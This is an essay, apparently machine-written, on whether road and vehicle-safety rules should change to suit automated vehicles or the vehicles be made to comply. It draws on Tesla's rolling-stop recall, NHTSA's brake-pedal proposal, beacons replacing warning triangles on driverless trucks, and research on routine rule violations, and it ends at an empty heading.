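# Rewriting rules to fit machine behaviour versus making machines fit the rules

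## The choice between changing the rule and changing the machine

Most laws about conduct were written for people to follow. Many of them now also apply to automated machines, and some of these machines behave in ways that look safe but break a rule. Lawmakers can then change the rule, or engineers can change the machine, and it is often unclear which of them should. Most of the evidence comes from road traffic, because automated and partly automated cars already share the streets with people, under traffic codes written for human drivers. One well-documented case concerns stop signs.

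In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to a small group of customers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software, which drives the car while a human supervises. The update introduced a "rolling stop", which let the car go through all-way stops, junctions where every approach has a stop sign, without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it. The driver had to have switched the feature on, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

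Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, on January 10 and January 19, 2022, about a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs. The next day, Tesla decided to disable the feature, and it recalled 53,822 cars by sending them another software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature. Idaho has a similar rule for cyclists, who have been allowed to treat stop signs as yield signs under a 1982 state law.

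Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). NHTSA replied that federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), states that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla described its decision to recall the vehicles as voluntary. Brad Templeton's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022) says the regulator forced the change, and calls this a surprisingly bold use of regulatory power and "probably a terrible idea".

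The absence of crashes is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The feature was available for fifteen months, but Insurance Journal reported that only a few thousand cars had the software until the end of September 2021, and drivers had to opt in to an "Assertive" mode to get the rolling stop. A human was also watching the road each time. So few cars would probably have had no crashes even if rolling through were somewhat more dangerous than stopping.

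The human driver also matters legally. An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Tesla's 2022 software was not such a system, and both the company and the regulator, NHTSA, said that it did not make the cars autonomous. In October 2025, NHTSA took the same position on a faster Tesla driving mode called "Mad Max", telling reporters that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", as quoted in The Independent. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relayed reports that cars in that mode were already failing to stop for stop signs.

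When a vehicle has no human driver, someone has to work out whom the traffic code addresses. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes the idea that the vehicle "inherits" the driver's obligations as a reasonable starting point, though less convincing for some rules than for others.

### Why a rule and its purpose come apart

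The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of the problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule is a generalisation that somebody adopts to serve a goal, which Schauer calls its background justification. For example, a restaurant puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign because dogs tend to annoy diners. The rule is over-inclusive because it forbids harmless conduct, such as bringing in a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it allows harmful conduct, such as bringing in a bear. DeCew notes in a review of the book that Schauer does not regard such rules as defective. The counter-examples leave open whether to keep the rule or revise it.

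Requiring drivers to halt at stop signs is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough to keep people safe. At an empty junction with clear views, stopping protects nobody. And a driver who stops completely, looks at a phone and then pulls out in front of a cyclist has obeyed the duty to stop, though they may have broken other laws.

A machine's makers can correct for an under-inclusive rule by programming more caution than the law demands, and they will seldom need anyone's permission, but they cannot correct for an over-inclusive rule this way, because a car that skips a pointless stop has broken the law. Conflicts between rule and machine therefore arise almost entirely where the rule forbids too much.

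In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) gives two independent reasons for not letting every driver, or every car, act on a rule's purpose and ignore its text.

One is about error. People who may depart from a rule whenever departure seems harmless will sometimes misjudge what is harmless. So there are two quantities to compare. Suppose that faithful rule-following gives the wrong result in a share *p* of cases, with average harm *h*, and that free judgement goes wrong in a share *q* of cases, with average harm *k*. On this argument the rule is worth keeping as long as

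*p* × *h* < *q* × *k*

even though some of its results will look silly. Schauer's own illustration is a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand, set against one that makes ten. Pointing at one of the six does not show that the other procedure is better. Nor does the sum always favour rules, and Schauer says as much. It depends on who is deciding and in what setting, which is why a new kind of decision-maker reopens it. A carmaker can estimate *q* for its software before release, by testing how often the car takes an occupied junction for an empty one. Nobody can do that for each human driver.

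The other answer is that the power to apply a rule is separate from the power to revise it. Schauer imagines Congress deciding that 35 would now be a better minimum age for senators than the 30 that the Constitution sets. Even if Congress were right, it would have no authority to act on that view, because the Constitution gives it only the power to apply the rule here. The same objection applies to a police officer who adds a sensible exception to the closed list of cases in which officers may wiretap without a court order.

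Tesla's feature is open to both objections, one about error and the other about authority. State legislatures had required drivers to stop, with no exception for empty junctions. Tesla wrote an exception itself, in seven clauses, and installed it in tens of thousands of cars. Good data on missed pedestrians could have answered the worry about error, but not the one about authority, because Tesla had no power to make even an excellent exception.

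### Rules, standards and software

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a 55 mph speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates the two by when their content is set: lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while a court or an official sets a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did.

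Standards look like the natural cure for over-inclusion, because they state the purpose directly. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) tells what happened when Montana tried one. The state dropped its fixed speed limits and required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers disagreed about what that meant, and so did police officers and judges. Enforcement varied so widely that people could not tell how fast they might go, and the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague. Under a numerical limit, by contrast, a careful driver doing 70 in a 55 zone on a clear, empty Sunday morning gets a ticket, and a dangerous driver doing 50 does not break the speed limit. (Police usually allow a margin above the number, but drivers know roughly what it is.)

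Montana's drivers could follow "reasonable and prudent" without putting a number on it. For a self-driving car, an engineer has to set thresholds, or train a system that will contain them implicitly, before the car leaves the factory. Some of the conditions on Tesla's list are numbers, such as 5.6 mph and 30 mph. Others, such as "sufficient visibility" and "relevant" pedestrians, read like standards, but the car's software must still determine how much visibility is sufficient. So when a legislature gives machines a standard, the manufacturer ends up turning it into a rule, usually in private.

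In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) expect technology to remove this choice. Lawmakers would state a goal, and predictive systems would turn it into a specific command, or "micro-directive", for each situation. A stop sign might require cars to stop at 8 a.m. but only to roll through slowly at 3 a.m. This would remove much of the over-inclusion, and carmakers would no longer set the thresholds. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

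### Three ways to respond

When safe behaviour conflicts with a rule, lawmakers and engineers have three options. They can constrain the machine until it complies, revise the rule to make the forbidden conduct lawful for everyone or for a class of agents, or keep the rule and write an exception for stated circumstances.

The 2022 recall constrained the machine and left stop-sign laws unchanged. NHTSA has continued this approach with Tesla. In February 2023 the company recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because they failed to stop completely at stop signs, though PBS's *Regulators force Tesla to recall 363,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles* notes that Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent after 62 complaints about red lights, wrong-way driving and misused lanes, goes further by defining the alleged defect partly as responding to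 signals, signs or markings "in a manner that may constitute a traffic violation". This definition makes the traffic code a standard for judging whether the product is defective.

*No driver, No Regulation? (2022)* gives the main argument for making machines fit the rules, which is that automated vehicles must follow traffic law strictly, as human drivers do, or people will misread them and traffic will become more dangerous. The comparison with human drivers is the argument's weak point. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) observes that even the best human drivers do not follow every road rule all the time, and that software which enforces every rule without exception may fit badly among them. Making vehicles follow the law is also a hard engineering problem. According to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), automated vehicles often break traffic law because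 most of their models learn to drive from data, with no equivalent of the knowledge exam that licence applicants take. The paper proposes adding that step by using language models to derive driving requirements from the legal text.

Regulators are revising the rules for vehicle equipment. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping requirements for manual controls that a driverless vehicle does not need (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). A looser revision would be a "reasonable AV standard", which *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) suggests the industry might seek. It would give automated vehicles some flexibility and leave courts to decide afterwards how much.

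Exceptions are narrower, and easier to withdraw if they turn out badly, but nobody can foresee all the ones that will be needed. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that the exceptions to a legal rule cannot be listed exhaustively. A human driver who meets an unlisted case can improvise and explain it to a judge later. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* suggests that strictly compliant systems need a human override for cases where the law grants an exemption, which is sound advice if there is a human in the car to use it.

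### Three grounds for changing a rule

People who want a rule changed to suit a machine argue that the machine cannot comply, that it need not comply because it meets the rule's purpose another way, or that complying is more dangerous than departing from the rule. Advocates tend to conflate these arguments, but each requires different evidence.

Driverless trucks are a case where the machine cannot follow the rule. US rules require a truck driver who stops at the roadside to set out reflective warning triangles within ten minutes, and a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do it. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, granted a five-year exemption that allows flashing beacons instead (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). The exemption covers certain trucks with automated driving systems,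 but not ordinary trucks (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*).

An operator can easily prove that a truck with nobody in it cannot set out warning triangles, but leaving the cab empty is a business decision. The evidence that matters is whether the substitute beacons alert approaching drivers as early as triangles do, including in fog or round a bend. Triangles are placed on the road away from the truck, while the beacons are mounted on its cab. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, questioned the safety of the beacons, and measuring detection distances would be a good way to address that concern.

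The argument for leaving the pedals out of a car that no human drives is that the car does not need them. Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, without a permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors, and certified that it met all applicable federal safety standards. That certification may depend largely on Tesla's judgment that some standards do not apply to the car. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine, among other things, how far it does. Evidence that a car can do without a brake pedal has to start with what the pedal is for. If it is there only so that whoever drives can stop the car, braking tests on the automated system supply most of the evidence. But if it is also there so that a passenger can stop the car when its software fails, those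 tests do not show that the pedal is unnecessary.

The rolling stop is another example of this choice. Tesla's cars could stop, and Musk defended rolling through as harmless, without claiming that stopping was dangerous. In effect, the cameras were meant to replace the full stop by establishing that nobody was there. But the conditions in Tesla's report depend on whether the software *detects* a pedestrian. Testing Musk's defence would have required knowing how often the software misses a pedestrian who is present, and how many of those pedestrians a full stop would have given the car time to see. Tesla's report includes a count of known crashes but neither of these figures.

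Testing the claim that obeying the rules is more dangerous requires comparing cars that keep every rule with cars that sometimes depart from them, in the same traffic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* warns that overly strict vehicles may disrupt traffic or let aggressive drivers exploit them. It reports that some people therefore suggest mild speeding or rolling stops, although the legal duties remain. *No driver, No Regulation?* predicts the reverse, that departing from the rules will confuse people. A test track can show whether a beacon is visible or whether a car without pedals brakes in time, but it is much less useful here because the danger comes from other drivers' habits, which may change as they get used to the machines. Finding out which prediction holds would take crash records from mixed traffic, with strict and flexible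 cars at similar junctions.

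## Rules that assume a human driver

Many safety rules specify a part for a driver to use or a task for a driver to do. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, which has covered the brakes of US passenger cars and light trucks since 1995, requires a foot pedal for the service brake (the one that slows the car in ordinary driving) and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The pedal rule is a design requirement because it prescribes a part. The standard also contains performance requirements, which prescribe a result but not the method, such as being able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres.

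A car that never has a human driver can stop within the required 70 metres without a brake pedal, but the standard still requires one. NHTSA (2019) used this as its first example in a notice about barriers to driverless vehicles. In 2024, General Motors ended work on the Origin, an automated vehicle without certain manual controls, partly because of regulatory uncertainty about those controls, according to TTNews. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA published a proposal to change the standard.

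### From a pedal to a stopping distance

Two law firms describe the proposal in detail, in Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It turns the pedal requirement into a performance requirement in five steps:

1. NHTSA divides vehicles by whether they have "manually operated driving controls", a term it defined in 2022 while updating 13 standards on crash protection. Vehicles with such controls still need the pedal, even if they can also drive themselves.
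2. For vehicles without them, the proposal describes the pedal's function instead of the pedal. The "service brake control" becomes whatever component turns an electronic command into braking force, such as a linear actuator. The command has to come from a system on board, so a car that only a remote signal could brake would not qualify.
3. The starting point of the measurement moves. Stopping distance currently runs from the moment force reaches the pedal. Without a pedal, it would run from the moment the driving system transmits the command to brake.
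4. The test input changes too. Testers now press the pedal with a specified force, and in a car without one they would use an input that the manufacturer specifies.
5. The required stopping distances stay as they are.

The surviving requirements are fairly demanding. A car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, which takes an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s², a little over half the acceleration of gravity. Automotive Testing Technology International lists some of the others. With hot brakes, the car must stop from the same speed within 89 metres in at least one of two consecutive attempts. Above 15 km/h, no wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second. The parking brake must hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope and stay engaged mechanically, so that a loss of power cannot release it.

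NHTSA would also stop requiring parking brakes to work by friction, including in cars with human drivers. The requirement dates from a time when the parking brake might also have to serve as an emergency brake. Any mechanism that holds the car on the slope would be allowed.

Step 4 gives manufacturers some discretion. Engineers have no agreed digital equivalent of a driver stamping on the pedal, as Automotive Testing Technology International points out, so each company would have to define its own "maximum input" and persuade auditors that it represents a real emergency stop. An automated controller that detects hot brakes fading will also raise the pressure to compensate, and the proposal leaves open whether testers should switch that off. Leaving it on tests the car as it will actually drive, but could hide weak brakes until the controller has no more pressure to add.

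The standard has always had a larger gap. It measures the 70 metres from when a foot reaches the pedal, so it leaves out the time a driver takes to notice a hazard, which licensing and traffic law dealt with. In a driverless car, detecting hazards is part of the product, but the measurement still starts after detection. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres every second, so a car that easily passes the brake test could still hit a pedestrian if its software recognises them a second late. NHTSA acknowledges this in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, which presents the change as ensuring that vehicles "can physically stop when commanded", while the agency develops separate tests of how they behave in traffic.

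### The objection from emergency crews

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents licensing and traffic-enforcement officials in the United States and Canada, asked NHTSA to set requirements for passenger stop controls before allowing the pedal to be removed. AAMVA (2026) wrote that first responders have always been able to use a car's manual controls in an emergency, and that they will need them most when the automated system has stopped working. The association also objected that NHTSA was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. NHTSA plans to rely for now on its power to order recalls of defective vehicles.

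NHTSA points out that a passenger in a driverless car could press a pedal by accident or as a joke and override the driving system in traffic. That is a good argument against a pedal in the cabin, but a firefighter who finds a disabled car on a slope still needs a way to secure it. The pedal served more than one purpose, and the proposal sets a measurable requirement only for the main one, stopping the car while its systems work. A requirement that a trained responder be able to secure and move the car within a set time would cover the firefighter's case, with or without a pedal.

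NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period from July 27 to August 26 at a law firm's request. The change was still a proposal that autumn. Sidley notes that the existing requirements apply until a final rule takes effect, although manufacturers can ask for an exemption. The pedal requirement was therefore still in force when Tesla put its Cybercab into service, eight days after comments closed.

### Wipers and mirrors

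In March 2026, NHTSA proposed excepting vehicles without manual controls altogether from the standards for windshield defrosting and wiping systems, because these systems "do not fulfill the same safety need" when no person is looking through the glass. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wrote in *CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking* that it understood the rationale.

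The brake proposal stops requiring a particular part but still requires the same result, whereas the windshield proposal drops the wiper requirement without replacing it. Manufacturers may still fit wipers. Rain and frost can block a camera's view as well as a person's, and a camera mounted behind the windshield needs clean glass about as much as a driver does. NHTSA may be right that manufacturers will take care of this without a rule, since a car can't earn fares if its sensors are blocked. Even so, the old standards guaranteed the driver a clear view, and the proposal contains no equivalent for sensors.

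Mirrors raise the same difficulty. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that it makes no sense to require them on a vehicle no human will drive, which he called "pretty common sense". In July 2026 the agency was considering removing or amending the requirement. A few weeks earlier, Sidley had listed the standard on mirrors and backup cameras as a candidate for future change, with no proposal yet. Morrison is surely right that such a vehicle doesn't need mirrors, but it must still detect a child behind it when reversing. A performance requirement could state how small an object the car must detect, how close to the bumper and in what light.

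Revising a rule can also allow new equipment. Garner-Bunch reports that the lighting proposal of October 2026 would let automated trucks show cyan lights while they operate without human oversight, so that other motorists can identify them.

### Triangles and beacons

Driverless trucks are a clearer case of a machine that cannot comply, because nobody is aboard to set out the required warning triangles. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) describes the triangle rule as a de facto ban on driverless trucking.

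Waymo and Aurora, two developers of automated vehicles, applied for a five-year exemption from the rule so that they could use warning beacons on the truck's cab instead. FMCSA (2023), the federal trucking regulator, published their application for comment. Because the beacons flash, the companies also needed an exemption from a second rule, which requires such lamps to burn steadily. FMCSA refused the request in December 2024. Its decision records that the exemption would also have covered "other similarly situated companies" and "variants" of the beacons.

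Aurora sued, and on October 9, 2025, FMCSA granted it a temporary waiver. The company said it would then drop the lawsuit, according to Truck Drivers US. Other companies can use the waiver if they notify the agency and meet its conditions, and Kodiak Robotics has done so, Truck Driver News reports. One condition, set out in FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025), is that a carrier must report within five days any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should have been on. In April 2026, the agency requested comments on a five-year exemption, in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), and it granted one that October.

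Aurora publicly defended the beacons partly by comparing them to the flashing lights on construction and emergency vehicles, which drivers understand. The company adds that nobody has to walk beside fast traffic to switch them on, which is an advantage over triangles. Truckers who wrote to the agency, quoted by CDLLife, replied that emergency crews use flares or triangles as well as lights. One owner of a small fleet pointed out that triangles need no power and stay visible after a total electrical failure. That seems the strongest objection, because an electrical failure might be what strands the truck. A separate battery for the beacons might solve this problem.

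On a divided highway, the regulation puts the farthest triangle about 200 feet behind the truck, or up to 500 feet away where a bend or hill hides the truck. At 65 mph, a driver passes a triangle 200 feet back about two seconds before reaching the truck, and one 500 feet back about five seconds before. Beacons high on the cab may well be visible from farther away on a straight road at night, but they can't be placed ahead of a bend to warn drivers who can't yet see the truck.

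A trial of detection distances should therefore report results on bends separately, because a good average could hide a bad result there. It should also include a truck whose main power has failed. The crash reports that the waiver requires are useful, but they will take a long time to show much because few driverless trucks are on the road and collisions with stopped trucks are rare. A crash count is also hard to interpret without the number of roadside stops.

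### Rules that machines failed to follow

School-bus laws require drivers to stop when a bus is letting children on or off. These laws assume that someone will stop the vehicle, but they don't otherwise assume a human driver. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2,000 Waymo robotaxis after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles over the same problem.

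Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reports. One of its cars also drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, which ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) links to a recall of 3,500 vehicles. Hawkins (2026), *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*, gave a figure of 3,900 in late June. These numbers may sound worse than they are, because a software recall covers every car running the faulty version. The count therefore mostly tracks the size of the fleet, and the same car can appear in several recalls. It does not show how often a car actually passed a bus or entered a work zone.

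Robotaxis have also blocked fire engines and ambulances. In July 2026 Morrison called on the companies to fix this, and said that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". California went further in October with a rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Thirty minutes is a long delay in a house fire, so the penalty probably works better as a deterrent against abandoning a stuck car than as a definition of acceptable delay. Texas has required operators to hold a state authorisation since May 2026, and can suspend or revoke it.

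These failures matter even though crash figures are low. Austin's public dashboard listed a single collision involving an automated vehicle between January and early June 2026, according to ABC13 Houston. But a car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of one. The bus also blocks the view of a passing car's cameras as much as a human driver's, so a machine with better reflexes still has good reason to stop.

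### Why incapacity is not enough

A machine's inability to follow a rule is not enough reason to change the rule. If it were, perhaps regulators should have adjusted the rules both for Aurora's trucks, which cannot put out warning triangles, and for Waymo's cars, which could not reliably handle construction zones. But a car's inability to handle a construction zone does not reduce the danger to the people working there.

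Road law already expects human drivers to be able to follow the rules. If an applicant is too short-sighted to read road signs, the licensing office requires glasses or refuses the licence rather than excusing the applicant from obeying the signs. The equivalent for a machine is to narrow its operational design domain, as Waymo roughly did when it took its cars off the freeways. Making exceptions for whatever a machine cannot do would also give the least capable vehicles the most exceptions and their makers less reason to improve them.

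The history of the triangles supports the same conclusion. A truck with an empty cab could not set them out in December 2024, when the regulator refused, or in October 2025, when it agreed. That inability was a reason to ask whether something else could warn approaching drivers, but it was not evidence that anything could.

### Naming the hazard

In most cases, lawmakers can decide what to do with a rule by asking whether the hazard it guards against remains when no human drives. If the hazard is gone, they can drop the rule. If it remains, they can at most change the method it requires, and only once the machine has another way of controlling the hazard.

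| Rule | Hazard | When no human drives | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dashboard light when the parking brake is on | A driver sets off with the brake on | Gone, if the system monitors the brake | Drop the rule |
| Foot pedal for the brakes | The car does not stop in time | Remains, but the system can brake without a pedal | Drop the part, keep the distance |
| Wipers and mirrors | Whoever is driving cannot see | Remains, for the sensors | Set a result for sensors, then drop the parts |
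| Warning triangles | Traffic runs into a stopped truck | Remains | Allow a substitute that works as well |
| Stopping for school buses | A car hits a child | Remains | Fix the machine |
| Driving safely through construction zones | A car hits a worker | Remains | Fix the machine |
| Keeping clear of first responders | Help arrives late | Remains | Fix the machine |

The first row comes from the actual brake proposal. NHTSA would excuse driverless cars from lighting the parking brake warning, since the driving system tracks the parking brake itself. The cars would still need a warning light for brake system faults, visible from every seat, so that passengers can decide whether to keep using the car.

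The answer depends on how broadly the hazard is defined. If the pedal is also there so that someone at the scene can control a malfunctioning car, it is still needed, and the need may even grow. Morrison complained that fire crews have nobody to spare to move a stuck robotaxi. Even if they did, that firefighter could not drive away a car with no pedal or steering wheel.

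## Violations that everyone tolerates, once they are programmed

Human drivers roll through stop signs and drive slightly above the speed limit every day, and the police mostly let them. These are habitual violations, meaning breaches that most people commit routinely and the authorities seldom punish. An enforcement tolerance is the margin within which police or prosecutors choose not to act, although somebody has broken the law. Engineers who build a car to share these roads have to decide whether it should follow the law as written or do what human drivers usually do.

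### Why people break rules

*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a book chapter by the psychologist James Reason, sorts deliberate breaches of safety rules by their causes. Routine violations are corner-cutting habits that develop where the official procedure is clumsy and nobody does much to punish breaches or reward compliance. People hurrying to a bus stop wear a track across a park in the same way, instead of using the path. Optimising violations serve some personal goal besides the task, such as the thrill of driving fast. Exceptional violations occur in unusual circumstances for which people have little specific training or guidance. The chapter's example is the Chernobyl operators of 1986, who shut down one safety system after another to finish a test.

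People also break rules because they can't do the job otherwise. British Rail forbade shunters, the workers who couple wagons, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment of impact, when the buffers were squeezed together, so the shunters stood there anyway, and each year some of them died. James Reason argues that such conflicts arise because organisations respond to accidents by forbidding more and more actions, while the job still requires the same ones. These "situational" breaches often become routine because workers find the forbidden way easier.

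Rolling through a stop sign is usually a routine violation, and speeding can be routine or optimising. Most of the human causes disappear when software drives, because a computer gets no thrill from speed and stopping takes it no effort. The remaining reasons are to save the passenger time and to meet other drivers' expectations, so anyone defending a programmed violation has to weigh those benefits against the danger.

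The chapter also argues that harm tends to come from a mistake made during a violation, when there is less room to recover, rather than from the violation itself. A driver going 100 mph may be fine until they misjudge a distance. A carmaker therefore needs to know how often its software makes mistakes while rolling through stop signs or speeding, and how bad the results are. Its error rate in ordinary driving does not measure either.

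### A bad rule or slipping standards

If everyone breaks a rule, the rule may be badly made. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of workplace safety rules. In the first, rules are fixed limits set from above, and violations are bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the second, workers are the experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to varied real situations.

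James Reason gives some evidence for the second view. In the nuclear industry, nearly 70 percent of human performance problems stemmed from bad procedures. At a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, 56 percent of operators and 51 percent of managers used unofficial instructions that workers had written for themselves. In a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, supervision and punishment explained only 20 percent of the variation in rule-breaking, while four other factors explained 64 percent. *Bending the rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) describes these factors as expecting to have to bend the rules, confidence in being able to manage without them, opportunities for short cuts, and poor planning.

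Even so, the workers' own methods are not necessarily safe. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind in which people can fail to adapt a procedure when they need to, or adapt it and get it wrong.

A common breach can also be a sign that standards are slipping. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger popularised the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares that accident with the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later. NASA had known for years about both faults, eroding O-ring seals on Challenger and falling foam debris on Columbia. When a flight with little damage followed a bad one, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some incidents as too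 strange to happen again, and came to see others as normal because they happened so often.

According to Vaughan, NASA's staff mostly followed the agency's procedures and felt safer for doing so, and their conclusions were endorsed in the formal review before each launch. But they had normalised hardware that did not perform as expected. So a carmaker could send a programmed violation through every stage of internal review and still be drifting towards an accident.

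Challenger's last flight followed 24 launches without a failure, which sounds reassuring. But if each launch carries a risk *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row is

(1 − *p*)²⁴

and with *p* at 12 percent this is still almost 5 percent. A clean record of that length is therefore compatible with an appalling risk. As a rule of thumb, *n* harmless trials rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks larger than about 3/*n*. A driver who has safely rolled through 10,000 stop signs can rule out a risk above roughly 3 in 10,000 per sign, which is no great comfort to pedestrians.

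Better evidence would come from where people break the rule. If stop signs are too strict, drivers should roll through mainly where the view is clear, and stop where a hedge hides the side road. If they roll through both at the same rate, they are acting out of habit, and the fact that many do it is no argument against the rule. This test fits James Reason's criterion that whether an action is correct depends on how accurately the person perceived the hazard. A few roadside cameras could collect the data.

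*Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, found that staff thought many of their routine violations were unlikely to hurt anyone, but also that they tended to copy each other. One dispenser said that after seeing a colleague go against a procedure, "you think oh that's alright". A violation that spreads by imitation can become universal without anyone checking whether it is safe.

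A third clue is whether the breach keeps growing. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes how small erosions of standards accumulate when nothing bad follows, even though staff may be reporting near misses. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* says that workarounds in hospitals become entrenched under sustained pressure, and that relieving the pressure may bring back good practice. If it does, staff were cutting corners because they were short of time, and they need more of it. If they still avoid the procedure when they have plenty of time, the procedure itself should be reviewed.

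### What changes when software breaks the rule

A driver who rolls through a stop sign may hardly notice it. Software can learn to do the same by accident, since many driving systems learn from recordings of human drivers. But once the company sees the behaviour in testing and releases the car anyway, it has made a decision to allow the violation, which has a date and is probably documented.

A programmed violation also leaves evidence every time. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that automated vehicles record their own speed, location and braking, so even slight speeding can be identified when no police officer is there. They ask whether the authorities should bring a charge for every breach, and what that would do to the courts.

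Legislatures would also need to reconsider the penalties. Suppose police catch one speeding driver in a thousand and the fine is $200. Speeding then costs an average of 20 cents each time. If a car reports every offence and the fine stays the same, speeding becomes a thousand times more expensive, although no legislature has voted for a harsher law.

Human drivers roll through stop signs at different speeds and with different blind spots, but cars running the same software share the same blind spots. If 3,000 robotaxis each pass 100 stop signs a day, they make 300,000 crossings. Software that mistakes an occupied junction for an empty one once in a million crossings would do so about every three days, possibly in the same kind of light or with the same kind of pedestrian each time. However, one update can correct every car, so a regulator can change the whole fleet's behaviour by persuading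 one company, whereas offshore workers seem to respond weakly to punishment.

There is also a company to hold responsible. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), an analysis of consultation responses on British driving law, describes a plan for doing so. The person in the driving seat would not be liable for breaking driving rules while the automated system was engaged. The police would instead refer the matter to a regulator, which could penalise the organisation that had vouched for the system. Most respondents agreed with the plan.

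### Five hundred tickets in an hour

Legislators may have relied on the authorities overlooking small violations. In an experiment on how computers apply the text of a speed limit, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, each of whom wrote a program to detect speeding and issue mock tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

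The programmers had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but they had to decide how to interpret the law. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they could follow the letter of the law and punish every violation, or follow its intent and tolerate minor ones. They also had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many. That question had never needed a legal answer, because an officer with a speed gun takes a single reading.

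A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the possible total at more than 500 tickets for the one-hour trip. On most days the route had at most two police cars on it, and often none. The ticket total depends on counting each reading as a separate offence, so it reflects that interpretation more than the driving. Still, Robohub reports that the programmers told the researchers they would not want to drive under their own programs, except for one who would if she could add a back door for herself.

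Hartzog and colleagues conclude that inefficiency in enforcement is worth preserving. Because lawmakers probably assumed that enforcement would be expensive and somewhat lenient, the researchers want people to keep some discretion at one stage when a computer takes over another, such as detection. That leniency makes sense when ticketing human drivers, who drift above the limit without meaning to. The commuter's car exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set to it. The same leniency is harder to justify for a manufacturer that chose the speed in advance.

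### Ten percent plus two

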